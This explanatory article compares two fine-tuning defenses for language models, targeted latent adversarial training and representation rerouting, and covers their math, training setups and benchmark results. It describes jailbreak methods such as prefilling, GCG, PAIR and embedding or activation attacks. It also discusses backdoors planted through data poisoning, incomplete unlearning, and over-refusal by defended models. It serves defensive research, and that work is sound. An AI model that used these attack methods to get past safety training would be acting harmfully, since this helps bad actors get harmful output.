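# Targeted latent adversarial training compared with representation rerouting

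## Hidden activations and why safety training is bypassed

Targeted latent adversarial training (targeted LAT) and representation rerouting (RR) are two methods of fine-tuning a language model so that it stops giving harmful answers. Both train on the model's hidden activations, the vectors of numbers it computes between its input and its output, rather than only on its text. Targeted LAT searches for the change to those vectors that is most likely to produce a harmful answer, and trains the model to behave well despite the change. RR moves the vectors that lead to harmful answers toward a target that the researchers set in advance, without searching for such a change.

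Researchers proposed both methods in the summer of 2024 for much the same reason. Models trained to refuse harmful requests still complied when a user found the right phrasing, and growing evidence suggested that ordinary safety training had suppressed the models' harmful abilities without removing them.

### The residual stream

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Almost all current language models are transformers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a series of layers around a shared channel called the residual stream. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer reads the stream and adds its result to it, so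 at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, while the feed-forward layers between them work on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

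The residual stream is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Researchers have tested both methods on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and a stream 4,096 numbers wide. In this model, a twenty-token request produces about 82,000 numbers after each layer.

Layers add to the residual stream without overwriting it, so information persists there until a later layer cancels it. This makes the stream a convenient place to intervene. A researcher can add a vector at a chosen depth, and the remaining layers will process the result as if the model had computed it. Targeted LAT uses such vectors, with a limit on their length, as its perturbations.

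### What fine-tuning changes

A model gets most of its abilities from pretraining on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) describes full fine-tuning as starting from the pretrained weights and repeatedly adjusting all of them to make the example answers more probable. Refusal training is fine-tuning on examples that pair harmful requests with refusals. Its loss depends only on the output text, so the hidden activations change in whatever way produces the refusals.

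Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of compute and memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and trains a small correction BA, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. The matrices B and A are long and thin, and the rank r of the adapter is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, which has about 16.8 million weights, an adapter of rank 16 has 131,072, or 0.8% as many. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model, and subtracting BA at any point recovers it. This is useful for RR, which compares activations during training with those of a frozen model, an unchanged copy of the original.

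### Suppression without removal

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) examined how much fine-tuning changes what a model can do. The experiments used small transformers whose abilities were known exactly, because the researchers had either compiled them into the weights or taught them from artificial grammars. In one task, a model that could count how often a certain symbol occurs in a string was fine-tuned to count a different symbol. In some of the training strings, the two counts differed by a constant, so the model could get those strings right by running the old counter and adding the constant. Fine-tuning tended to produce thin additions of this sort, which the researchers call wrappers, and left the old ability in place. Pruning a few weights or neurons brought it back, a simple classifier could still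 extract the old answers from the activations, and further training on some of the original data revived the ability within a few gradient steps.

These were toy models, although the team saw similar behavior in language models trained on simple children's stories. More recently, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight full-size open chat models on harmless data and compared their answers to harmful requests before and after. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at first refuses to explain how to rob a bank. After 200 steps of LoRA training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, it starts to lay out a plan. Nothing in Alpaca presents bank robbery as acceptable, and so few ordinary examples are unlikely to have taught the model to plan one. More likely,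 the model already had the ability and fine-tuning weakened its refusal. Of the 138 fine-tuned models, 84 showed an increase of at least ten percentage points in how often they complied with harmful requests. Alpaca weakened refusal in every LoRA run on the seven main models, while math word problems mostly left it intact.

Cao and colleagues also fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe still separated the two almost perfectly in all 138 models, even in one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The separation shrank a few tokens later, at the last position before the answer begins, where models with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation, against 87% in models whose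 refusal held. A probe measures what information the activations carry, not whether the model uses it, so the result does not fully explain why refusal fails. It does show that refusal can weaken a great deal while the activations still carry the distinction that refusal should depend on.

Both methods start from this view. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), who introduced RR in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argue that training on outputs gives a model internal states that lead to refusal, but that an attack that gets past the refusal can still reach the states that lead to harmful text. They also note that many different inputs can lead to the same harmful answer, so a defense that acts on the activations behind the answer does not need a list of the inputs. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), who introduced targeted LAT for general use in *Latent Adversarial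 Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, cite the wrapper results directly. They hypothesize that hidden activations represent a behavior more abstractly than text does, and that training a model while its activations are under attack will remove more of the mechanisms that produce the behavior. Experiments are needed to tell whether either method removes the mechanisms behind harmful behavior or only suppresses them more firmly.

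### Jailbreaks, backdoors and unlearning

Researchers have tested the two methods on three problems in which suppression and removal come apart.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a harmful request. Some jailbreaks use persuasive stories or invented personas, others put the request in a rare language or in code, and others use strings of gibberish that a program has optimized for the purpose. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer in a compliant tone and lets the model continue. Researchers usually measure a defense by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets an answer that a grader judges harmful.

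The grader is usually another language model, and the attack success rate (ASR) depends considerably on the choice of grader and requests. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any extra defense, Zou and colleagues report an ASR of 12.4% on plain requests and 84.9% under prefilling. Sheshadri and colleagues, using a different grader, report 8.6% and 48.8% for the same model. Both teams find that prefilling the first few words of the answer undoes much of the refusal training, as one would expect if the harmful ability were only suppressed, but they differ on the size of the effect. Sheshadri and colleagues also checked their grader by hand and estimate that, in some cases, most of the attacks it marked as successful had failed. ASRs from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and the safest comparisons are within a single experiment.

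A backdoor is a behavior planted in training that appears only when a trigger is in the input. An attacker might poison the training data so that the model writes harmful text whenever the input contains a certain odd phrase. The model acts normally without the trigger, so developers who do not know the trigger cannot find the behavior through ordinary testing and have no examples of it to train against.

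Unlearning is training meant to remove a body of knowledge from a model while leaving the rest. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gives a common standard, under which the model should behave like one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. Retraining is too expensive to do routinely, so researchers rely on substitutes. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,157 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each has four options, so a model that guesses scores 25%.

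Successful unlearning requires a score near 25%, but a model with that score can still retain knowledge that its answers do not reveal. Li and colleagues used linear probes to look for such knowledge in models they had treated with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), their own fixed-target loss, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. Fine-tuning is a harsher test. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model treated with RMU regained its original performance on the unwanted material within 50 steps of fine-tuning on a mixture that contained it. A model that had never seen the material, because the researchers had filtered it out before pretraining, needed 350 steps. RMU had evidently left behind much that made relearning quick, so a loss on hidden activations does not guarantee removal. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that even fine-tuning on harmless text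 that does not contain the target tends to bring forgotten content back.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Targeted LAT is a form of adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put into its standard mathematical form for image classifiers. Small changes to an image, invisible to a person, can make a classifier give the wrong label. The remedy is to train on the worst such changes:

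$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, and L the loss, which is high when the model is wrong. S is the set of changes δ that the attack may make. The inner maximization searches for the allowed change that most increases the loss on each image, with the weights fixed. The outer minimization is an ordinary training step that adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed images. Training alternates between the two.

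Targeted LAT uses an L2 bound to define which perturbations are small enough to be in the set S. A perturbation's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, may not exceed ε. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, so it is in S when ε = 5 but not when ε = 4.

The inner search usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD). The algorithm computes the direction that would most improve the attack, takes a step that way, and, if the step has gone beyond the bound, moves the perturbation back to the nearest allowed point. With ε = 5, a step from (3, 4) to (8, 6) produces a vector of length 10, which the projection halves to (4, 3). A handful of steps is usually enough. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from as many as 100,000 random points around a single image and found that nearly all runs ended at similar loss values, which suggested that PGD was finding changes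 close to the worst possible. The protection covers only changes inside S, so a model that resists every perturbation shorter than ε may fail immediately against a longer one or a different kind of attack.

Text poses a difficulty that images do not. A pixel can become slightly darker, but a word cannot become a slightly different word, so the gradient does not lead directly to a better attack. Hidden activations are continuous, and Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, moved the attack there. They divide the model into a first part f, which turns the input into activations, and a second part g, which turns the activations into an output, and add the perturbation in between:

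$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The perturbation represents the effect of inputs that nobody has thought of, and the method does not assume an attacker with access to the model's internals. Some perturbed states correspond to no possible text. Casper and colleagues regard this as an advantage because training then covers failures for which no one has found an input. But they also clip the perturbed activations to the range seen in normal use, to keep the search out of irrelevant regions.

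Their version is untargeted, meaning the perturbation only pushes the model away from the right answer, in any direction. On image classification, latent training improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and resistance to new attacks 68% more than input-level adversarial training did, but on text classification the advantage was about 1%. In some settings, both kinds of training made a language model with a backdoor more likely to show the backdoor behavior. Targeted LAT changes the inner search to look for perturbations that produce one specific unwanted behavior, such as compliance with a harmful request.

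RR's loss compares two sets of activations using cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of two vectors' corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It depends only on the vectors' directions, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1, while (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles, have a similarity of 0. RR trains the model until its activations on harmful text have a similarity near 0 with the frozen model's activations on the same text.

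### Origins

Targeted LAT and RR come from separate lines of work. Adversarial training in vision led to experiments with perturbed activations in image models from 2018 onward, and then to Casper and colleagues' untargeted LAT in March 2024. They left targeted attacks to future work. The other line begins with *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which presents techniques for reading concepts such as honesty from a model's activations and for controlling behavior by changing them. (That paper also uses the abbreviation LAT, for an unrelated technique called linear artificial tomography.) RMU applied the idea to unlearning in March 2024. RR followed in June 2024 and targeted LAT in July, developed concurrently by two teams.

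## Representation rerouting on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B

Zou and colleagues published RR in June 2024 and presented it at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, later that year. Their main experiments use two open chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before RR training, and without any attack, Mistral complied with 57.8% of harmful requests and Llama-3 with 12.4%. RR training took 20 minutes on one data-center GPU.

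The team calls the approach "circuit breakers", after the device that cuts an electrical current when something goes wrong. A model trained with RR may still begin a harmful answer under attack, but the text usually turns into gibberish before it reveals anything useful.

### The training loop

RR needs a frozen copy of the model and a second, initially identical copy with LoRA adapters. Training changes only the adapters. RR also needs a harmful set of text, which contains the kind of answers the model should be unable to give, and a retain set, on which the model should behave as before.

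At each step, the algorithm draws a batch from both sets, runs both copies on all of it, and compares their activations at layers 10 and 20. It computes one loss for the harmful text and another for the retain text:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\cos\big(h_{\text{frozen}}(x_s),\, h_{\text{new}}(x_s)\big)\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \big\lVert h_{\text{frozen}}(x_r) - h_{\text{new}}(x_r)\big\rVert_2$$

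Here x_s is harmful text, x_r is retain text, and h stands for the activations of each copy. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

Suppose the frozen model's activation on a harmful text is (3, 4). The rerouting loss is 1 if the trained copy's activation points the same way, 0.6 if it is (5, 0), and zero if it is at right angles to the original. At (−3, −4) the cosine is −1, but ReLU keeps the loss at zero, so moving past the right angle doesn't reduce the loss further. Without ReLU, the loss would be lowest at the exact opposite of the original activation. That would be a poor result, because the opposite activation contains the same information with the sign flipped.

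The retain loss measures the distance between the two activations, so it is stricter than the rerouting loss, which ignores length. For example, (6, 8) and (3, 4) point in the same direction but are 5 apart. Activations on retain text therefore have to keep both their direction and their length.

The algorithm adds the two losses with weights that change during training:

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\,\mathcal{L}_s + c_r\,\mathcal{L}_r, \qquad c_s = \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\Big), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

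T is the total number of steps, 150 in these experiments, and t is the current step. For Llama-3, α is 10, so the rerouting weight falls from 10 to 7.5 at the halfway point and 5 at the end, while the retain weight rises from 0 to 2.5 and then 5. For Mistral, α is 5, so both weights are half as large throughout.

This schedule suits the losses' starting values. The LoRA adapters contribute nothing at first, so the two copies of the model have identical representations, with a cosine of 1, the maximum, on harmful text and a distance of 0 on retain text. Early training therefore mainly needs to change the representations of harmful text. As the adapters change, the model also begins to drift on ordinary text, but by then the retain loss has enough weight to correct the drift.

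The adapters are in every linear module of layers 0 through 20, so the top 11 layers of Llama-3-8B keep their original weights. The loss has no term that trains the model to refuse. Its output on harmful text becomes incoherent instead, probably because the top layers receive activations unlike any they processed in pretraining.

### Harmful answers without their requests

Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and answers on a wide range of topics. They planned to test on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks, so they removed any example whose wording overlapped too much with a HarmBench request, using a BLEU score of 0.3 as the cutoff. BLEU measures shared phrases, so the filter removes near copies but can leave other examples on the same subjects.

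For Llama-3, the harmful requests were then deleted from the training data and only the answers were kept. An activation depends on all the earlier text, so when a refusal-trained model processes a harmful request, its activations already reflect that it is about to refuse. Rerouting those activations would damage the refusal behavior and leave largely untouched the ones rerouting is meant to change, which the model computes once an attack has got past its refusal. Without the request, the model processes a harmful answer already under way, and its activations are closer to those of a model that is complying.

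Most of the retain set comes from UltraChat, a collection of instructional conversations, and XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. For Llama-3, the retain set also includes examples of the model refusing harmful requests. The retain loss preserves these refusals, so RR acts as a second line of defense if they fail.

The team tested both choices on Llama-3 by leaving them out one at a time and averaging the ASR over six attacks. When the harmful set included harmful text that bypasses refusal, the ASR fell from 5.8% to 2.5% and general ability barely changed. Surprisingly, the ASR fell further, to 0.6%, when the team left the refusals out of the retain set, but the score on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that a language model grades out of ten, dropped from 8.0 to 7.7. The published model therefore gives up some robustness to preserve general ability.

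Neither measure was necessary for Mistral, which had no refusal training to protect.

### A family of rerouting losses

The cosine loss is one of several that Zou and colleagues considered. Each moves activations on harmful text toward a target. Some keep the same target throughout training, and others draw a new one at every step.

RMU, the unlearning loss that Li and colleagues designed, uses a single point. It draws a random vector u with entries between 0 and 1, scales it to length 1, and keeps it for the whole of training. The loss on unwanted text is the average squared distance, over all tokens t, between the activations and a multiple of u:

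$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\Big[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \big\lVert h_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\big\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

L_f is the number of tokens in the text x_f, and c sets the norm of the target vector. Li and colleagues found that increasing the norm of activations in early layers made it hard for later layers to process them. They add a retain loss similar to RR's, except that the distance is squared, and train only three layers.

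The constant c is hard to choose because a suitable value depends on the model and the layer. One way to avoid choosing it is to scale both the activation and the random vector to length 1 before taking the distance, so that only direction matters.

The cosine loss replaces the random vector with any direction at right angles to the frozen model's activation on the same text. In a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, these directions fill a space of 4,095 dimensions, so many different activations can satisfy the loss. The target also differs from token to token, whereas RMU moves the activations for all unwanted text toward the same point. Zou and colleagues argue that the aim is to make the activations useless for producing the harmful answer, and that moving them away from the original serves this aim more directly than moving them toward something arbitrary.

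They compared the losses on both models, again averaging over six attacks.

| Loss | Llama-3: ASR (%) | Llama-3: MT-Bench | Mistral: ASR (%) | Mistral: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR (cosine) | 2.5 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| RMU (one fixed random vector) | did not converge | – | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| New positive random vector at each step | 9.7 | 8.0 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| New zero-centered random vector at each step | did not converge | – | not reported | – |

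On Llama-3, RR's cosine loss was clearly the best. On Mistral, both losses with random vectors gave a lower ASR than RR, and RMU's was less than half of RR's, but both also reduced general ability more. Zou and colleagues prefer the cosine loss mainly for its stability. These results support that reason better than a claim that the cosine loss is always the most robust.

Later work suggests why the RMU loss failed on Llama-3. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) applied RMU to each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from the third to the last, with c fixed at 6.5. RMU worked in layers 3 to 10. From layer 11 on, the activations were longer than c from the start, their length did not change during training, and the loss did not converge. When they made the target five times as long as the frozen model's activation,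 unlearning worked at most layers. RR acts at layers 10 and 20, and layer 20 is in the range where the original loss failed. This cannot fully explain the failure, since the RMU loss did converge on Mistral, and how well the team had tuned c for each model may also have mattered.

Zou and colleagues do not explain why new positive vectors worked and zero-centered ones did not, but the likely reason is that positive vectors point in similar directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random vectors with entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, and each lies about 30 degrees from the direction in which every entry is equal. The target's direction therefore changes little from one step to the next. Zero-centered vectors have a similarity near 0 with each other and average close to zero, so training toward a new one at each step gives the model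 no consistent direction.

The cosine loss doesn't specify where harmful activations should end up. Zou and colleagues suggest that a more meaningful target, such as the refusal direction, might be better, and leave it to others to try. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) do something similar, training a model to move its activations on harmful requests away from those of a second, frozen model and toward a refusal direction, computed beforehand from the difference between refusing and complying activations.

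None of these losses directly makes harmful text less probable. *Training with Honeypots* (2026), which uses the RR loss as part of a newer defense, points out that training could shift or disguise a model's harmful activations while leaving the harmful words about as likely as before. Low training loss is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the case for RR depends on how the model responds to attacks.

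### Results on HarmBench

The evaluation covers ten conditions, one with no attack and nine with different attacks. Some attacks only require sending text to the model. The manual attack uses jailbreaks that people wrote, PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request until the target complies, and the multilingual attack translates the request into six languages, including Mandarin and Guarani. GCG uses the model's gradients to find a string of gibberish to append to the request. The two most invasive attacks bypass text. One optimizes the vectors that the model receives as input, and the other, the RepE attack, adds to the residual stream a direction that makes refusal less likely.

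The researchers evaluated the answers with HarmBench's grader and checked its results by hand. For comparison, they included R2D2, a Mistral model that its developers had trained against GCG. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Attack | Mistral | R2D2 | Mistral + RR | Llama-3 | Llama-3 + RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Manual | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
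| AutoDAN | 93.4 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| TAP-Transfer | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Multilingual | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Input embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| RepE | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| **Average** | **76.7** | **31.7** | **9.8** | **38.1** | **3.8** |

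RR cut the average attack success rate by 87% on Mistral and 90% on Llama-3. Its training data contains no attacks, and the team hoped this would help it protect against more than a particular set of them. R2D2, which was trained on GCG attacks, resists GCG better than RR does but still complies with 59.9% of requests under PAIR and 46.9% under prefilling. However, the team chose RR's settings using attacks from HarmBench's validation set, so they had some knowledge of how the method would be tested.

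Prefilling and the attacks on embeddings and the residual stream account for two thirds of the undefended Llama-3's summed attack success rates. Over the other seven conditions, the average was only 17.8% without RR and 2.4% with it. In absolute terms, RR reduces success rates much more for attacks that require control over the start of the answer or access to the model's internals.

The drop under prefilling, from 84.9% to 3.3%, most directly supports the idea behind RR, because it shows that RR still works after the point at which a model would normally refuse. But prefilling is also the attack that most resembles RR's training data, since in both cases the model is given a harmful answer that has already begun.

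PAIR, which rewords requests, remained the most effective of the attacks that use ordinary text, succeeding on 23.3% of requests against Mistral and 7.5% against Llama-3. A reworded request can lead to an answer in an unusual form, such as a story, whose activations may be less similar to those used in RR training. Wertheizer and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their own defense on Llama-3 lowered the ASR of TAP, another attack that rewords requests, only from 50% to 42%.

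### The cost to ordinary use

Rerouting hardly changed the models' scores on benchmarks of general ability. Llama-3's MT-Bench score went from 8.05 to 8.00 and Mistral's from 7.60 to 7.53. Llama-3's average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 68.8 to 68.3. Its largest loss was on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 78.6 to 76.8. R2D2 scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench, but its developers had used only supervised fine-tuning, so adversarial training may not explain the whole gap.

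Over-refusal rose more noticeably. The team took 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and counted how many each model refused. For the RR models, they also counted garbled output as a refusal. They detected garbled output by the low probability a language model assigned to the text. Llama-3's rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% and Mistral's from 2.0% to 3.4%. R2D2 refused 10.6%, and Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model, refused 20.6%.

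Answering a harmless request with gibberish is arguably worse for the user than politely refusing it. WildChat contains mostly ordinary requests, which are the easiest to tell apart from harmful ones. The problem looks larger on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Wertheizer and colleagues found that RR garbled 77% of Llama-3's answers on a benchmark of harmless requests designed to provoke over-refusal.

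### Cygnet, images and agents

Zou and colleagues also built Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that combines RR with other ways of controlling activations. Its ASR was 0.0% in nine of the ten conditions and 7.9% under the attack on input embeddings, averaging 0.8%. It scored 8.21 on MT-Bench and 71.9 on the knowledge and reasoning tests, both higher than the original model. These are the best results in the paper, but they are hard to attribute to RR alone because Cygnet includes other changes.

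Attacks on models that accept images are a harder test in one respect, because an attacker can adjust pixels smoothly, which makes a successful attack much easier to find than with words. The team applied RR to the language part of LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B and tested it on 133 harmful requests with images. The attack could change each pixel's color values by up to about an eighth of their range, over 1,000 steps. Under this attack, the original model complied with 91.0% of the requests and the RR model with 14.3%. Giving the original model a written instruction to refuse harmful requests reduced its compliance to 12.0% on unaltered images, but under attack it complied with 96.2%, more than without the instruction. The RR model's scores on two tests of image understanding stayed within half a point of the original model's.

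The team tested RR on agents, which act by calling software tools, after adding examples of harmful and harmless tool calls to the training data. They wrote 100 harmful requests, such as sending a fraudulent email. RR lowered Llama-3's compliance from 58% to 8%. When the team forced the model to begin its response with the name of the tool, much as in prefilling, RR lowered compliance from 82% to 14%. RR did not reduce the model's ability to use tools for ordinary tasks.

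### Reading activations instead of changing them

If harmful answers have recognizable activations, a developer could monitor for those activations without changing the model. Zou and colleagues tried this with harmfulness probes, small classifiers that they trained on activations from the same harmful and retain sets. The probe checks every token of an answer, and if it flags one, the system stops the answer and shows a refusal. They set the threshold so that the probes stopped about as many harmless WildChat answers as RR did.

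Averaged over five test conditions, a linear probe lowered Llama-3's attack success rate from 32.6% to 9.0%, a small neural network lowered it to 6.8%, and representation rerouting (RR) lowered it to 3.1%. On Mistral, the gap between the small network (14.3%) and RR (11.2%) was narrower, and the network did better than RR against manual jailbreaks and the attack on input embeddings.

The probes had an easier test because the attacker did not know about them, whereas the gradient and embedding attacks on the RR models targeted the defended model directly. Even so, the probes achieved most of RR's improvement over refusal training without changing the model. Zou and colleagues credit this success to constant checking, which forces an attack to keep the activations looking harmless throughout the answer, not just when the model decides whether to refuse. RR has the same benefit, and because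 its defense is part of the weights, it needs no extra software when the model runs. A developer could also use both.

### Weaker transfer between topics

RR needs examples of the answers to prevent, but not a list of attacks. To test how far the protection generalizes, the team split the harmful examples into six categories and trained a separate model on each.

Each Llama-3 model had a low ASR on the category it was trained on, between 0.0% and 8.2%. ASRs on the other categories depended heavily on the training category. The model trained only on broadly harmful content averaged about 9% on the other five categories, while the model trained only on cybercrime averaged about 49%. The cybercrime model had an ASR of 4.4% on cybercrime and 80.1% on misinformation. Training on chemical and biological harms also generalized poorly, with ASRs of 73.3% on misinformation and 59.0% on cybercrime.

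Mistral generalized better than Llama, and its cybercrime model averaged about 19% on the other categories. Nobody has explained the difference between the two models. In both, broad categories protected more than narrow ones.

These results limit the claim that RR is independent of the attack. RR generalizes well across ways of asking for a harmful answer, but much less reliably across subjects. If it had disabled a general mechanism for producing harmful text, training on cybercrime should also have protected against misinformation. The pattern fits better with many separate regions of activations, each of which the training data has to reach. This favors training on a broad set of harmful examples, and it leaves developers exposed to kinds of harm they didn't think to include.

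The team also limited its claims to conversations with a single request and answer. These experiments do not address attackers who work toward a harmful answer over several turns.

### Attacks without limits on the input

The most serious criticism came within weeks, in July 2024, when Schwinn and Geisler reached an ASR of 100% against the RR models with unrestricted changes to the input embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each input token. Zou and colleagues had reported 9.6% and 15.7% for their own attack of this type, so those lower figures reflected the limits of their attack more than the strength of the defense.

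RR made harmful answers much harder to reach through text, but this result indicates that it suppressed the ability to produce them rather than removing it. If some input, however artificial, still gets a harmful answer, the weights still contain what is needed to produce it.

Under Zou and colleagues' own version of the attack, RR models complied far less often than undefended models, so the finding does not show that RR makes a model worse. The attack also requires direct access to the model, so it is mostly a concern for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users of a commercial chatbot can send only text. Zou and colleagues had already called attacks on input embeddings unrealistically strong. Wertheizer and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own defense, where an attack on the embeddings still succeeded on 40% to 88% of requests against their two largest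 models.

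## Targeted latent adversarial training against jailbreaks

RR has no loss term for refusal, and a model trained with it often responds to attacks with garbled text. Targeted LAT, like ordinary refusal training, trains the model to refuse clearly, but it does so while an algorithm pushes the model's hidden activations toward a harmful answer. Sheshadri and colleagues released the method in July 2024 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They also used it to remove backdoors and strengthen unlearning, but most later work on the method concerns jailbreaks.

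### One training step

Each training example has a harmful request x, a refusal c and a harmful answer r. The team showed Mistral-7B examples from AdvBench, an existing collection of harmful requests, and had it write more. They kept requests of medium length, grouped similar ones and took one from each group. Zephyr-7B-Beta, a version of Mistral fine-tuned to be helpful, wrote the harmful answers, and Llama-2-7B-chat wrote the refusals.

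Each step starts with a search for perturbations, with the model's weights fixed. The search adds a perturbation to the residual stream at each of layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, then adjusts all four together by projected gradient descent, keeping each within its own bound ε. The team found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, and settled on four evenly spaced layers as a rule of thumb.

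The perturbations cover only the request's token positions, because the attack and the defense train on different answers and share only the request. Perturbations there still affect the answer, because attention layers carry information from the request to every later token. For a twenty-token request and a stream 4,096 numbers wide, the search adjusts about 330,000 numbers across the perturbed layers.

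The search minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P\big(r \mid g(f(x)+\delta)\big)\; -\; \log\Big(1 - P\big(c \mid g(f(x)+\delta)\big)\Big), \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon$$

As before, f is the part of the model below the perturbation δ, and g is the part above it. The first term moves the model toward the harmful answer. It is 4.6 when that answer has a probability of 0.01, 0.69 at 0.5, and almost zero when the answer is nearly certain. The second term moves the model away from the refusal. It is 4.6 when the refusal has a probability of 0.99 and falls toward zero as the refusal becomes unlikely. Neither term can go below zero, so once the refusal is improbable, making it less likely barely reduces the second term, and any large further reduction must come from making the harmful answer more likely.

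The formula uses the probability of the whole answer, which is tiny for a long answer even when the model is very likely to give something like it. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.00003, which would leave the second term close to zero from the start. The team's unlearning experiments use a token-by-token version of the same term, which avoids this problem.

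Once the search ends, the perturbations stay in place and the weights change. The defense loss is the attack loss with the two answers exchanged:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defense}} = -\log P\big(c \mid g(f(x)+\delta)\big)\; -\; \log\Big(1 - P\big(r \mid g(f(x)+\delta)\big)\Big)$$

The model must now make the refusal probable and the harmful answer improbable from the same activations that favored the harmful answer. The attack and the defense have separate losses, so this differs slightly from the min-max problem that Mądry and colleagues defined, in which the attack raises the same loss that the defense lowers. If both answers have a probability of 0.1, for instance, the attack loss and the defense loss are both about 2.4, and either side can still lower its own loss considerably.

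A model that refused everything would do very well on the defense loss, so training needs a third loss, on harmless requests and without any perturbation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}} = \sum_{(x,y)} -\log P\big(y \mid g(f(x))\big)$$

Here x is a harmless request and y a helpful answer. This is ordinary fine-tuning, and the team used it for Llama-2, with conversations from UltraChat. For Llama-3 they replaced it with a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's predictions have moved from the original model's. In its usual form, for a single next token, it is

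$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\Vert\,p) = \sum_{w} p_0(w)\,\log\frac{p_0(w)}{p(w)}$$

where p₀(w) is the original model's probability for token w and p(w) the trained model's. If the original model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty is zero as long as the trained model does the same, and about 0.19 if it gives them 0.5 each. The team found that the KL penalty generally gave better results. A likely reason is that fine-tuning pulls the model toward the style of the UltraChat answers, while the penalty only holds it to its own earlier behavior.

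Training updates the weights to minimize the sum of the defense and benign losses, and the next batch starts a new search. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives typical settings from a later implementation: 500 steps, each with 16 search iterations followed by four updates to a rank-64 LoRA adapter, and a bound of 6.0. That implementation uses a true min-max objective, the loss on the harmless answer minus the loss on the harmful one.

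### Separating LAT from the methods beneath it

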